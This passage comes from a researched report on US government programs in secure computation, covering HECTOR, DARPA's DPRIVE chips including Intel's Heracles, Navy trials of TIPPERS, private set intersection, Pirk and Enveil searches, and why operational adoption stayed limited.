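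HACCLE could estimate in advance the resources a program would need, for example by counting rounds of messages, but a person still had to choose the protocol and decide whether the parties might cheat. A compiler also cannot determine whether the permitted result reveals too much.

### HECTOR's plans and its unpublished results

The larger program that RAMPARTS had prepared for, Homomorphic Encryption Computing Techniques with Overhead Reduction (HECTOR), funded HACCLE. *HECTOR Proposers' Day Brief* (Heiligman, 2017) set out IARPA's plan for tools that would help design a system, estimate its cost, compile it and verify that it was secure. The planned test applications included sealed auctions, elections and treaty negotiations.

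Heiligman, the program manager, also gave an example from intelligence work. The US court that approves secret foreign-intelligence surveillance could issue a warrant as a cryptographic key that would permit one specified search of a phone company's database. Cryptographic checks could then show the public that the search had stayed within the warrant, without revealing the target's identity.

IARPA planned one year of design, two years of building and two years of improvement. It wanted individual protocols to become ten times faster by the end of the third year and 100 times faster by the end of the fifth. The final target for combinations of protocols was only a tenfold speedup. Heiligman cited widespread reports that fully homomorphic encryption made each multiplication a million times slower. A hundredfold improvement would still leave multiplication 10,000 times slower.

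IARPA planned to test the new programming languages by giving each team 20 unfamiliar problems and a month to solve them. Evaluators would count the correct solutions and the lines of code, and judge how easy the code was to understand. The test would show how much a language could express, but it would be weaker evidence that ordinary programmers could use it, because the language's own designers would write the solutions.

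The program started well behind schedule, as the plan and dates in IARPA's *HECTOR* and ODNI's *IARPA Announces Launch of HECTOR* (2019) show.

| | Plan of July 2017 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | September 15, 2017 | September 29, 2017 |
| Proposals due | October 30, 2017 | December 1, 2017 |
| Launch | April 15, 2018 | Announced September 13, 2019 |
| End of five years | 2023 | 2024, if the program ran its full length |

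Galois, IBM, Stealth Software Technologies, Northeastern University and Purdue University led the five teams. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had evaluated SPAR, shared the testing with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Galois received $15.2 million over five years for Verona, which was to extend Julia so that data scientists could write secure programs. The company listed military data sharing between nations as one possible use.

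HECTOR appears to have no public evaluation, unlike the SPAR pilot, which Lincoln reported on in detail. IARPA's program page lists HECTOR's aims and refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. The teams produced papers and software, including HACCLE, which anyone can download. Without an evaluation, though, it is unclear whether HECTOR met its speed targets or whether programmers outside the teams could use its tools.

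### Why homomorphic encryption is slow

HECTOR excluded special-purpose hardware, which DARPA took up instead. Such hardware is needed because of the way homomorphic encryption hides data. *HEIR* (2025), which describes a newer compiler, explains that all modern schemes hide the message in random noise.

An early, much simpler type of scheme shows what goes wrong. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a 1, the owner takes a random multiple of 101, adds a small even number as noise and then adds the 1. The result might be 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0. Dividing 714 by 101 leaves 7, so the message is 1.

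Another encryption of 1 is 4 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 409, with a remainder of 5. A server that does not know the key can multiply the two ciphertexts to get 292,026. The remainder is now 7 × 5 = 35, which is odd, so the owner correctly reads 1 × 1 as 1. If the server multiplies by 409 again, the remainders multiply to 35 × 5 = 175. This is more than 101, so the owner gets a remainder of 175 − 101 = 74, which is even, and incorrectly reads 1 × 1 × 1 as 0.

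Real schemes tolerate far more noise, but they have the same problem. Long calculations need a periodic noise-reducing step called bootstrapping. *Does Fully Homomorphic Encryption Need Compute Acceleration?* (2021) describes this step as necessary to keep the noise below the level at which decryption fails. The owner gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, which the server uses to run the decryption procedure on the noisy ciphertext while everything remains encrypted. This produces a new ciphertext that holds the same message with less noise. Bootstrapping is itself a long encrypted calculation, so a program may spend much of its time on it.

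The owner can postpone bootstrapping by using larger ciphertexts, but these are slower to process. In a typical modern scheme, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials. If each has 32,768 coefficients of 800 bits, the ciphertext is about 6.5 megabytes. It can hold thousands of numbers, so the size is tolerable for large batches of data but wasteful for a single number.

An ordinary processor also has to split these long coefficients into pieces it can handle, and it spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Flavio Bergamaschi, who belongs to a homomorphic encryption standards group, told The Stack that the volume of data, computation and movement had long been the bottleneck.

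### What DARPA asked of its chips

DARPA (2020) invited proposals for its Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE) program. The goal was a chip that could calculate on encrypted data in at most about ten times as long as an ordinary computer takes on unencrypted data. The following year, DARPA (2021) chose teams led by Duality Technologies, Galois, SRI International and Intel.

DARPA's account of the starting point was inconsistent. Tom Rondeau, the program manager, estimated that encrypted calculation was about a million times slower than ordinary calculation, but said in the same announcement that a one-millisecond calculation would take weeks under encryption. At a million times slower, it would take only about 17 minutes; to take two weeks, it would have to be more than a billion times slower. Such figures depend heavily on the calculation and the computer, so a chip that meets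 the tenfold goal on one task could miss it badly on another.

According to *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024), DARPA wanted a DPRIVE chip to run a seven-layer neural network on an encrypted image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, in under 25 milliseconds. This test covers the whole task, including moving data and cleaning up noise, so it is a better measure of practical usefulness than the speed of a single multiplication.

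Early results often covered less than that. *TREBUCHET* (2023) reports that one DPRIVE design achieved a speedup of 35,500 times over conventional processors. The designers concentrated on the arithmetic and left the effects of moving data on and off the chip for the next phase. USC Viterbi's *TREBUCHET* (2023), a university article about the same project, puts the overhead of homomorphic encryption at roughly 100,000 times, a tenth of Rondeau's estimate.

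### Intel's Heracles

Intel demonstrated its chip, Heracles, in early 2026. It works only on homomorphic encryption and cannot run an operating system or ordinary software. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* describes a liquid-cooled card with 8,192 arithmetic lanes, which apply the same operation to many coefficients at once. The chip has 48 gigabytes of fast memory beside it and 64 megabytes of working memory inside, so that the lanes spend less time idle. It also has circuits for bootstrapping.

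In Intel's comparison on seven operations common in homomorphic encryption, Heracles was between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon server processor. All About Industries' *Intel shows functional FHE accelerator for calculations on encrypted data* reports that, in a demonstration, Heracles cut the time for an encrypted query from 15 milliseconds to 14 microseconds. This speedup of about 1,070 times is at the bottom of the range. A person waiting for one answer would not notice the difference, but 100 million such queries in a row would take 23 minutes instead of 17 days.

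Both computers in these comparisons were working on encrypted data, so the figures show how much Heracles improves on a Xeon, but not how close it comes to unencrypted computing. Intel does not appear to have published a comparison with unencrypted computing, which DPRIVE's goal requires. Estimates of the original slowdown allow only a rough guess.

| Estimated slowdown on ordinary processors | Slowdown left if Heracles is 1,074 times faster | Slowdown left if Heracles is 5,547 times faster |
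|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 9 times | 2 times |
| 100,000 times | 93 times | 18 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 931 times | 180 times |

The first row fits the slowdown of thousands to tens of thousands of times reported by IEEE Spectrum and quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. The second row is USC Viterbi's figure, and the third is Rondeau's. *FHECore* (2026) gives a range of 100 to 100,000 times, even for simple functions. DARPA's tenfold goal is achievable only if the original slowdown was at the lower end of these estimates.

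Even this guess may overstate Heracles's performance, because seven separate operations do not make a complete program and the unencrypted version of a task could also use a specialized chip instead of a Xeon. Buyers have no standard way to check. Alexandru, Bergamaschi and colleagues say in *A New FHE Benchmarking Suite* (2026) that existing speed figures apply to particular software libraries, isolated operations or individual papers. They propose a set of complete tasks on which anyone could compare systems.

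Heracles is still a major technical advance. It is a working chip, while many earlier accelerators existed only as designs, and a thousandfold gain cuts a calculation from several days to several minutes. Intel has announced no plans to sell it. FHECore takes the cheaper approach of adding circuits for encrypted arithmetic to graphics processors, which data centers already use. Today's graphics processors have to break large numbers apart and put them back together, which takes nearly 40 percent of the time spent on one of the most important steps.

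Faster chips would help most when one organization wants to use another's computer without revealing its data. They would help less with the MPC protocols that governments that distrust each other might run between their own servers, because those servers spend much of their time waiting for each other's messages.

### Training models together and proving secret facts

DARPA also funded work on two narrower tasks. The first was machine learning on data from several owners. *CSL* (2023), a page from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the Cooperative Secure Learning program, led by Joshua Baron, who had also managed Brandeis. The program was to build working prototypes that let organizations improve a model together while keeping their existing data and models private. The page lists MPC, homomorphic encryption and differential privacy among the candidate methods but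 gives no results.

Suppose three navies want to train a model to recognize smugglers' boats, but none will share its photographs. A model contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. In one common method, each navy uses its own photographs to work out how it would change each weight. For one weight, the navies might propose changes of +4, −1 and +3. They can add these with secret shares, as they did with their hospital berths, so that none sees another's proposal, and then apply the average change of +2. They do this for every weight, then repeat the whole process many times.

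The finished model can still leak information about its training data, because it may have memorized an unusual photograph. A navy could test it with pictures of a secret boat, and unusually high confidence would suggest that the boat was in the training data. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise during training, but the noise also makes the model less accurate, especially for boats that appear in only a few photographs.

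DARPA's SIEVE program (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation) worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which ESPADA's designers had wanted to use to check hidden queries. SIEVE aimed to make these proofs practical for much larger and more complicated statements. For example, a researcher might want to prove that a program has a serious flaw without revealing how to exploit it. The researcher turns the statement "this input makes the program crash" into a circuit and commits cryptographically to the secret input. The proof then shows others that the circuit outputs "yes" for that input, without revealing the input.

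This works well for a software flaw because everyone can agree on the program. The problem of false inputs returns when the proof concerns facts about the outside world. For example, a company could prove that a secret log contains no record of a break-in, but not that the log is complete.

### AI and the mathematics underneath

AI coding tools could weaken the case for special compilers, since a programmer can now ask a model to write code for an unfamiliar cryptographic library. No published study appears to have tested how well this works for secure computation. The main danger is that a program that leaks private data can still return correct answers, so a programmer who does not understand the cryptography may never notice the leak. Automatic checks like HACCLE's would be useful for code written by an AI model or a person.

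AI has had a clearer effect on attempts to break encryption. By early December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused their AI-enabled research on cryptography at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the NSA and several technology companies had just warned that some widely used encryption algorithms were weaker than previously thought. DiMolfetta and Dille (2026), in *Post-post-quantum encryption?*, report separate findings by Anthropic about encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The findings are theoretical and do not threaten current systems, but experts told them that organizations need to be able to change encryption schemes quickly.

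Wheatley does not say that homomorphic encryption is affected, but *HEIR* points out that all its modern forms depend on one family of mathematical problems, known as learning with errors, in which an attacker has to find secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Some new standards for resisting quantum computers depend on the same family. An efficient solution could expose data encrypted under every current homomorphic scheme, including ciphertexts an adversary had copied years earlier. Intelligence agencies often need to keep sources secret for decades, so the risk matters more to them than to most users. HECTOR did not examine this risk because IARPA had excluded research into whether the underlying problems were hard to solve.

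A compiler that can produce code for several protocols would make a broken protocol easier to replace. A specialized chip is less adaptable, and all three schemes that Tom's Hardware lists for Heracles depend on the hardness of the learning with errors problem. Basic secret sharing does not depend on a hard mathematical problem, but neither a better compiler nor a faster chip can stop the holders of the shares from colluding.

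## What reached exercises, analysts and allied networks, 2018 to 2026

A few systems built on secure computation were used outside the laboratory while researchers worked on better compilers and chips. Sailors tried one aboard a destroyer, and US government programmers reported operational use of another. No government appears to have announced that it routinely uses secure computation to combine its secrets with an ally's. For daily work, allies are building ordinary networks that let approved people read shared data.

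| System | Furthest stage publicly reported | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| TIPPERS, which tracks people and equipment aboard ship | US Navy exercises in 2019 and 2020 | Its developers and the Navy |
| A tool that keeps navies out of each other's exercise areas | Demonstration | Its developer |
| Pirk, private search software from the NSA | Operational use | Its government developers |
| Enveil's encrypted search | A pilot and several contracts, plus claims of operational use | Mostly the company |
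| Duality's planning system for coalitions | Demonstration | The company |
| Project Overmatch's coalition network | Preparation for a 2026 exercise | The Navy |

### Tracking a destroyer's crew

The sensor team in DARPA's Brandeis program had built TIPPERS to control who could use data about people's movements in university buildings. In August 2019 the team installed it on a warship for Trident Warrior, an annual exercise in which the US Navy tests new technology. The Navy photograph *NAVWAR Tests Experimental Military Technology at Trident Warrior 2019* (Naystatt, 2019) identifies the ship as the destroyer USS Russell.

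*Transitioning from testbeds to ships* (Archer, August and colleagues, 2020) describes the installation. The team gave 30 smartphones to sailors who volunteered and placed 32 Bluetooth beacons in the library, gym, store and mess deck, where the crew eats. Each phone recorded which beacons were nearby, and TIPPERS used these readings to locate the sailor carrying it. The project's Wi-Fi covered only the library and mess deck, so phones in the gym and store held their readings until they were back in range. An alert about a fall in the gym might therefore have arrived late.

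The team tested ten uses, including counting people on the mess deck, detecting falls and spotting unregistered phones. Mehrotra and colleagues write that TIPPERS "performed flawlessly" in all ten, but they developed the system and give no error rates.

TIPPERS used three privacy technologies. Stealth's PULSAR and Galois' Jana, both described earlier, stored data in protected form and calculated on it. The third, PeGaSus, added noise to a continuous stream of counts, such as the number of people in each room, to make them differentially private.

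The team ran these technologies mainly on simulated movements, because four instrumented spaces and 30 phones were too few to show the activity of a whole ship. Navy staff supplied typical schedules for different jobs, and a simulator moved an imaginary crew through more than 70 spaces for two weeks, producing more than 2.3 million records of phones connecting to Wi-Fi. The team loaded these records into the protected databases and used PeGaSus to add noise to the resulting counts. The exercise therefore tested the sensors on real sailors, but provided much weaker evidence that the privacy technologies could handle live data from a ship.

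Noise also made the system less useful for immediate decisions. An error of three people hardly matters if 200 people used a room during the day, but it could make a room with two people look empty. Archer and colleagues therefore focused on counts over six and 24 hours. In an earlier laboratory demonstration for the Navy, a security officer first saw noisy counts and could then request exact ones, or individual movements in an emergency. The system logged each request so someone could later check whether it was justified.

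### What a commander could learn about one sailor

Almost every enlisted sailor the team approached on the mess deck raised privacy concerns, asking questions such as "are you tracking me?" The researchers then studied how much a commanding officer could learn about one sailor from average times alone. Because the real movement data was classified, they simulated 150 sailors whose stays had the same averages and spread as the real ones.

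Archer and colleagues assumed a commander who already knew how long every sailor but one had stayed. Suppose 20 sailors used the gym one evening and the commander knows 19 of their times. If the system published the exact average, the commander could multiply it by 20 and subtract the 19 known times to find the last sailor's time, as with the hospital berths.

To prevent this, the study used differential privacy, adding noise with an average size of 1/(nε) minutes for n sailors. The parameter ε limits how much a one-minute change in a sailor's stay can affect the published result, a weaker protection than hiding whether the sailor was there at all. When the commander multiplies the average by n, the noise grows to an average size of 1/ε minutes. Noise of this type stays within 2.3 times its average size 90% of the time, so the commander's error is usually at most 2.3/ε minutes.

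With ε = 3, that is about 46 seconds, and with ε = 0.5, it is 4.6 minutes. These figures agree with the study, which used a more elaborate method and found that the commander could guess a stay to within one minute at ε = 3 or more, but only to within four or five minutes at ε = 0.5 or less. The average stay was eight or nine minutes, so the stronger privacy setting left an error of about half the average stay.

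The noise distorts the average only slightly in a large group. With ε = 0.5, the published average for 20 sailors would usually be within 14 seconds of the truth, but for two sailors it could easily be off by two minutes. Archer and colleagues left it to a separate study to assess how useful the noisy averages are. They also found a few sailors whose habits were so regular that the commander could guess their times well even with strong noise.

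### What the Navy kept

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Navy tried TIPPERS on a pier in San Diego. The U.S. Navy's *NAVWAR Trident Warrior Team Assesses New Tracking Technology for COVID-19 Mitigation* (2020) reports that 30 people moved between marked zones carrying phones with radio tags. On the first day, June 27, the developers had trouble detecting when two people had been less than six feet apart for two minutes. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the test succeeded when it was repeated on July 6.

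Unlike the noisy averages, contact tracing required medical staff to identify people. They could choose an infected sailor's name from a list, see whom the sailor had met and map the sailor's movements. Privacy then depended on who could open the application. According to the Navy's account, TIPPERS could anonymize data and restrict it to authorized staff, but doctors could not have used anonymous records to decide whom to quarantine.

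In October 2020 the team took an improved version aboard ship for the next Trident Warrior. The team ran seven demonstrations with the help of 10 to 20 sailors a day. These included reporting a fire, checking that sailors had reached their emergency stations and catching visitors in restricted areas. Mehrotra and colleagues describe several of the demonstrations as preserving privacy, but they do not say whether PeGaSus or the protected databases were running.

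They call the "successful transition to US Navy" the project's key achievement, and cite the exercises and a 2021 innovation award from NAVWAR, the command that develops the Navy's information systems. But neither the exercises nor the award means the Navy adopted the system. The Navy wrote only that TIPPERS had shown "potential" for enforcing quarantine and tracing contacts. TIPPERS was one of 24 technology experiments in the 2020 exercise, according to Gamboa (2021). Navy researchers continued to work with the university team, but the Navy does not appear to have announced that any ship uses the system.

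Even full adoption of TIPPERS would not have solved the coalition problem of protecting one country's secrets from another. All the sensor data came from one navy's ships and personnel, and the people querying it belonged to the same navy. TIPPERS could show how to protect sailors' privacy from their commanders, which is also a real problem.

### Keeping exercise areas apart

One of Galois' prototypes came closer to that problem. Two navies that exercise in the same region may run into each other, or mistake each other's ships for a threat, but neither wants to share its plans. Galois built a tool that uses private set intersection (PSI) to find only where their plans overlap.

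*Fast and Fuzzy Private Set Intersection* (2014) describes a similar problem, in which two countries, Blue and Orange, want to found colonies that don't overlap. Each country turns its areas into points on a grid, and the two then look for points in common. Suppose two navies, also called Blue and Orange, divide the sea into 16 squares.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
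| **2** | | Blue | Blue | |
| **3** | | Blue | Both | Orange |
| **4** | | | Orange | Orange |

The navies want to learn that they both plan to use C3, and nothing about the other six squares. Galois has not published the details of its protocol, but a common method works like this:

1. Both navies use the same public rule to turn each square into a number.
2. Blue raises its four numbers to a secret power and sends them to Orange.
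3. Orange raises them to its own secret power and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own four numbers to that power, shuffles them and sends them to Blue.
4. Blue raises Orange's four numbers to Blue's secret power and looks for matches.

Suppose the rule turns C3 into 3, Blue's secret power is 2, Orange's is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 23. Blue sends 3², which is 9, and Orange returns 9³, which is 16. Orange sends 3³, which is 4, and Blue calculates 4², which is also 16. The results match because the order of the two powers makes no difference. If Blue's B2 starts as 9, it ends as 3, and if Orange's D4 starts as 4, it ends as 2, so neither matches. Real systems use far larger numbers, which make it impractical to work out the secret powers.

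The secret powers are necessary because there are so few squares. If Blue only used a public rule to turn each square into a scrambled code and sent the codes, Orange could calculate the codes for all 16 squares and look up Blue's plan. The same method would work on a map with a million squares, since a computer can calculate a million codes in seconds.

Blue now knows that Orange listed four squares and that C3 is a conflict, and it can tell Orange about the conflict. But if Blue had listed all 16 squares, it could have learned Orange's entire exercise area. The navies can limit each list to four squares, but four runs with different lists would still cover the map. They would also have to limit the number of runs or require each navy to commit to its plan in advance.

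Exact matching also misses areas that are close but don't overlap. If Blue's area stopped at the edge of column B and Orange's began at the edge of column C, PSI would find no conflict even though their ships could be a few meters apart. One navy can add a safety margin around its area, but this causes more false alarms. Because two navies can safely use C3 on different days, they could match combinations of square and hour, but the lists would grow quickly. An area of 100 by 100 kilometers contains 10,000 one-kilometer squares, or 240,000 combinations over a day.

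Drone operators face the same difficulty but have much less time. *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Collision Detection for UAVs using PSI* (2026), a thesis with a supervisor from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes a prototype for drones that share airspace. The prototype predicts each drone's path for a short period and converts it into small blocks of space and time, including a safety radius. Two drones may collide if their paths share a block. ShareSat, the satellite system described earlier, calculates a collision probability from each satellite's orbit and uncertainty. The drone prototype uses PSI to check only whether two plans overlap, which takes less computation but depends on choosing sensible blocks.

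In a later article, Galois reports that it has demonstrated its PSI technology to "U.S. defense agencies and others", but it does not name the agencies or mention a trial by two navies. The conflict-avoidance tool should therefore count as a demonstration, even though the mathematics suits the problem well. The article also describes a PSI prototype for two offices in the US Department of Education that are not allowed to share student records with each other. Galois built the prototype in two months, but the department had not put it into use when the article was written.

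### Searching outside data without showing the question

Intelligence analysts also need to hide their queries when no ally is involved, for example when checking from a secret network whether a suspect's phone number appears in a commercial database on the open internet.

A 2018 data sheet from the company Enveil describes the two usual ways to avoid this. The agency can skip the search, or it can put the number through a formal release process, which takes time and still exposes the number. An official forwarded the data sheet to colleagues at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and the office later published it in *Follow Up re Enveil and DataWalk* (Barber, 2020).

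The NSA had developed software for hidden searches of this kind. US government programmers offered it as an open-source project called Pirk and explained its origin in the Apache Software Foundation's *Pirk Proposal*. Pirk uses the Paillier scheme, a form of homomorphic encryption, for private information retrieval, according to the foundation's introduction to the software.

Paillier is one of the older schemes in which multiplying encrypted numbers adds the numbers inside, so raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number inside. Suppose a database has four slots that contain 12, 7, 20 and 5, and the analyst wants the third. The analyst sends four encrypted numbers, E(0), E(0), E(1) and E(0). Fresh randomness makes each one look different, so the server cannot tell which contains the 1. The server raises each to the power of the matching slot and multiplies the results:

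E(0)¹² × E(0)⁷ × E(1)²⁰ × E(0)⁵ = E(0 + 0 + 20 + 0) = E(20)

The analyst decrypts this and gets 20. The server has done the same work on all four slots, and its operator cannot tell which one the analyst wanted. A public rule can assign every phone number to a slot, so the analyst does not need to know how the database is arranged.

This method protects only the searcher. The server can read its own database, and the *Pirk Proposal* assumes that the searcher already has permission to use the data. IARPA's SPAR systems, which ten operators tried in the 2015 pilot, also had to check hidden queries against the owner's rules and keep the rest of the database from the searcher. Pirk did neither, so it could do without the independent server that SPAR needed. It is therefore better suited to searching public or purchased data than an ally's secret files.

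The *Pirk Proposal* also contains the clearest government statement that anyone was using such a system for real work. It told the foundation that "there is already operational use of Pirk" to support the argument that the project was unlikely to be abandoned. The government employees making that argument had a reason to stress the project's success, but they worked on the software and were in a good position to know. They did not identify the users, the data or the number of searches. The final entry in the Apache Software Foundation's *Mirror of Apache Pirk (Incubating)*, from about 2017, records the open-source project's retirement, but does not show whether the government stopped using its own version.

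### Enveil's contracts and claims

Ellison Anne Williams, one of Pirk's initial developers, had worked on the technology for 12 years as a senior researcher at the NSA. She left in 2015 and founded Enveil the following year, according to SecurityWeek's *Encryption Firm With NSA Roots Raises $10 Million*. Enveil launched its product, ZeroReveal, in July 2018.

The Air Force gave Enveil two small-business awards that began in 2019 and totaled about $1.8 million. The award record, *Cognitive Aerospace Trusted Edge Sensing*, describes searches of data on the military's unclassified network, sent from its secret and top-secret networks. Enveil didn't need another government's consent because the same department controlled all of these networks.

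According to the same award record, the science and technology office of US Special Operations Command completed a pilot in which Enveil's ZeroReveal Gateway searched several data sources in real time. Enveil then proposed to connect commercial data brokers without installing its software on their systems. The record does not explain how this would hide a search from a broker whose system can answer only readable queries. The abstract reads like a sales brochure for Enveil's product, so the company probably wrote it.

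Two later contracts moved beyond search. Enveil (2024) announced that the US Army had chosen it as one of two companies to provide secure AI for Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build and run machine learning models. The Army would encrypt a model trained on sensitive data, then run it on data held in a less trusted place. The encryption would stop the operator of that place from reading the model for clues about what the Army was looking for.

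The other contract came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military. Oxford (2025), in *Enveil Secures DIU Contract to Advance Hybrid Space Architecture Data Capabilities*, reports that Enveil was to work alongside the US Space Force and help military teams analyze government and commercial data about objects in space. The contract followed an earlier phase of the same project.

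Oxford adds that ZeroReveal is "already deployed at scale". Enveil had claimed in its 2018 data sheet that its core technology had operated at scale in sensitive environments, where analysts assume an intruder has broken in. The company profile in the World Economic Forum's *We need a new information-sharing paradigm. Here's why* uses almost the same words. These statements appear to come from the company, so their repetition adds little support for the claim.

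The contracts are better evidence, but they support a more modest claim. The Air Force and Army awards came through a small-business research program that pays companies to develop and adapt products, and they show that military offices wanted the technology enough to fund it. The Special Operations pilot suggests that at least one office tried it on several data sources. No agency describes its own routine use of ZeroReveal in these accounts. The government statement about operational use concerns Pirk, which shares an origin with Enveil's product but is different software.

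### Duality's coalition demonstration

Duality Technologies, which also led one of DARPA's chip teams, has offered its software for work between allies. Its founders first named it Genome Safe and planned to protect health records, according to Fortune (2018), but they soon saw wider uses.

International Security Expo's *Secure Fire Coordination for Allied Coalitions* describes a Duality demonstration in which several countries combine sonar recordings, shipping patterns and estimates of mine risk. The system trains AI models on this data and recommends safer routes for a fleet, while each country keeps its own data. This would go further than the conflict-avoidance tool, because the countries would learn from one another's data as well as receive warnings about overlapping plans.

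The demonstration relied partly on confidential computing, which protects data with hardware as well as encryption. The processor decrypts the data inside a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This is usually much faster than calculating on encrypted data, but every country has to trust the chip's manufacturer and accept the risk that someone will find a flaw in the sealed area. The description does not specify which steps relied on hardware protection and which relied on encryption.

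Duality's document does not name any navy that took part or supplied data. The company wrote it to attract visitors to its stand, so it is good evidence of what Duality wants to sell to coalitions, but not of what any coalition has used.

### The networks allies are building

Allied forces share data every day, and their newest projects are meant to make this faster. Through Project Overmatch, the US Navy is working to connect its ships, aircraft and command posts. It is also developing a coalition network with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

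The partners have agreed on a joint project office. David Flowers, who leads Overmatch's international work, said in Defence Industry Europe's *Five Eyes partners deepen ties with U.S. Navy Project Overmatch* that each of the other four countries could send up to two people. Canada had already placed a representative with the project, and the Navy planned a coalition laboratory in San Diego where the partners could test their connections continuously. According to NAVWAR's *Project Overmatch and Five Eyes Coalition Partners Strengthen Ties* (2025), officers from the four countries spent two weeks there in September 2025, developing the network and preparing for RIMPAC 2026, a large naval exercise in the Pacific.

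US Indo-Pacific Command has a similar project for a wider group. Defense One's *The military's zero-trust plans are about to face a big test* (2023) describes the command's Mission Partner Environment, a network meant to connect US forces with partners such as the Philippines and Taiwan. The network's designers had to let partners in while keeping certain American secrets from them. The command planned to test the network's security in a wargame.

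The command's answer is an approach called zero trust. On an older network, a person who has logged in can often reach most of what is there. A zero-trust network checks every request separately. Suppose a Philippine officer asks for the position of an American ship:

1. The network confirms the officer's identity and checks that the device is approved.
2. It reads a label attached to the position, which lists the countries and roles allowed to see it.
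3. If the officer meets the conditions, the network sends the position in readable form. If not, it refuses.

Partners need a common way to identify people and a common set of labels, because a label that one country's system cannot read will either block useful data or fail to protect it. SRI's PRIME platform, which Brandeis researchers tested on the simulated typhoon, applied similar rules to individual data fields and then ran encrypted calculations. The coalition networks only apply rules, which automate decisions about who may read something. Much of what a coalition needs, such as messages, maps and orders, is useful only if people can read it.

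A label cannot let others calculate with a number they are not allowed to see. If two of the three navies in the hospital-berth example marked their figures as shareable and the third did not, a planner on such a network could add up only those two. Secret sharing could include the third figure in the total without showing it to the planner.

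## Why operational use stayed limited

Few agencies of any kind use secure computation for routine work. No navy appears to use it even to add up hospital berths, which takes only a few additions with secret shares. Researchers, contractors and officials have suggested several obstacles, each of which should have left different evidence.

| Suggested obstacle | What should have happened if it were the main one |
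|---|---|
| Slow execution | Agencies first adopted small tasks that could wait |
| Immature software | Projects failed at the programming stage, and use grew as tools improved |
| Benefits that users cannot see | Agencies adopted it only where they had no access to the data before |
| Legal and security approval | Delays began before anyone computed anything, even with harmless data |
| Rules that are hard to specify | Systems with very simple rules succeeded |
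| Results that leak | Data owners refused after studying what the output would reveal |
| Ordinary sharing that is good enough | Agencies chose older or weaker methods although the new one worked |
| Secrecy | Agencies used it, but only hints reached the public |

### Small tasks that could wait

Slow queries may have limited operational use. Jana, the encrypted database from DARPA's Brandeis program, ran some queries up to 10,000 times slower than an ordinary database. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Privacy-Preserved Data Sharing for Evidence-Based Policy Decisions* describes a test of Jana on real records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers merged more than two million records from five datasets on homelessness services, mental health care, deaths, family interventions and jail. They asked four questions, including what share of people serving jail sentences had received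 publicly funded mental health care.

The researchers ran the same analyses on Jana and on FIDES, a system funded by the Department of Homeland Security that decrypts data only inside a sealed area of an Intel processor. Both systems gave correct answers. With nearly 200,000 records, Jana took almost three hours, while FIDES took a tenth of a second, about 100,000 times faster.

Three hours is too long for a social worker to wait with a family in the office, but it is acceptable for a county that wants a statistic about its jails. The county does not appear to have adopted either system, though it might have kept FIDES if speed were the main obstacle. It also already had a lawful way to let outsiders analyze its records, since it had shared them with the researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

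A trial at the US Department of Education tests the speed explanation more directly. For the department's study of how students pay for college, survey staff send students' Social Security numbers to the office that runs the federal student loan database, which returns the students' financial records. *A Federal Government Privacy-Preserving Technology Demonstration*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, reports that researchers used MPC to link the two sets of records and calculate average federal aid without either office seeing the other's data.

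A statistics analyst with no significant background in programming or cryptography ran 123 experiments on two ordinary cloud machines. The experiments took 4.8 hours of processor time in total, a little over two minutes each, and accurately reproduced the published averages. The study covers a whole academic year, so this delay would not have mattered. But Georgetown's McCourt School listed certification, legal, technical and training concerns that the department would have to address before deployment, and the department does not appear to have replaced the old exchange.

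Satellite operators have not adopted encrypted collision checks either, although they could usually wait the seven minutes that ShareSat needs. Slow execution can explain why nobody uses Jana for interactive searches that join large tables, but not why agencies did not use encrypted computation for small tasks that could tolerate delay. A faster chip such as Intel's Heracles would not have changed the outcome in any of these three cases.

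### A year spent largely on permission

The most detailed public account of the obstacles between demonstration and real use comes from a US federal case study that ran from September 2025 to August 2026. The National Science Foundation's statistics center sponsored the study through a public-private partnership called America's DataHub Consortium. The consortium requested proposals for an open-source MPC tool that would help build a complete picture of people's income from government and private data (America's DataHub Consortium, 2025). The contractor was to find the data, develop and execute the sharing agreements, and deliver a tool that worked from end to end.

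Stealth Software Technologies won the $1,350,447 contract, according to America's DataHub Consortium's *Secure Multiparty Computation*. Its partners included the Urban Institute and the Western Institute for Veterans Research. Stealth had already worked on SPAR, Brandeis and HECTOR, so few contractors could have brought more cryptographic experience to the project.

To save time, the team worked with synthetic data, invented records with the statistical patterns of real ones. It expected to get data easily from the bank JPMorgan Chase, which lists synthetic datasets publicly and where the team had a supportive contact. But the bank's terms restricted passing the data on, and the project involved several agencies and contractors. America's DataHub Consortium's *Secure Multiparty Computation*, which includes the project's lessons, reports that the bank's data governance staff declined requests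 for clarification and that the matter was still unresolved after about three months. The team advises future projects to allow four to six months to obtain commercial data of this kind.

In January 2026 the team obtained a synthetic dataset from a large US bank after someone at the bank advocated for the team. The dataset lacked variables the study needed to follow people over time, so the team had to look for another source.

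The Department of Veterans Affairs was more willing. The team had written a one-page brief, in the department's vocabulary, on how the project would benefit veterans. The veterans' research institute, which the project was paying, helped the team reach the officials who could decide. Still, a reorganization of the department delayed the synthetic health data.

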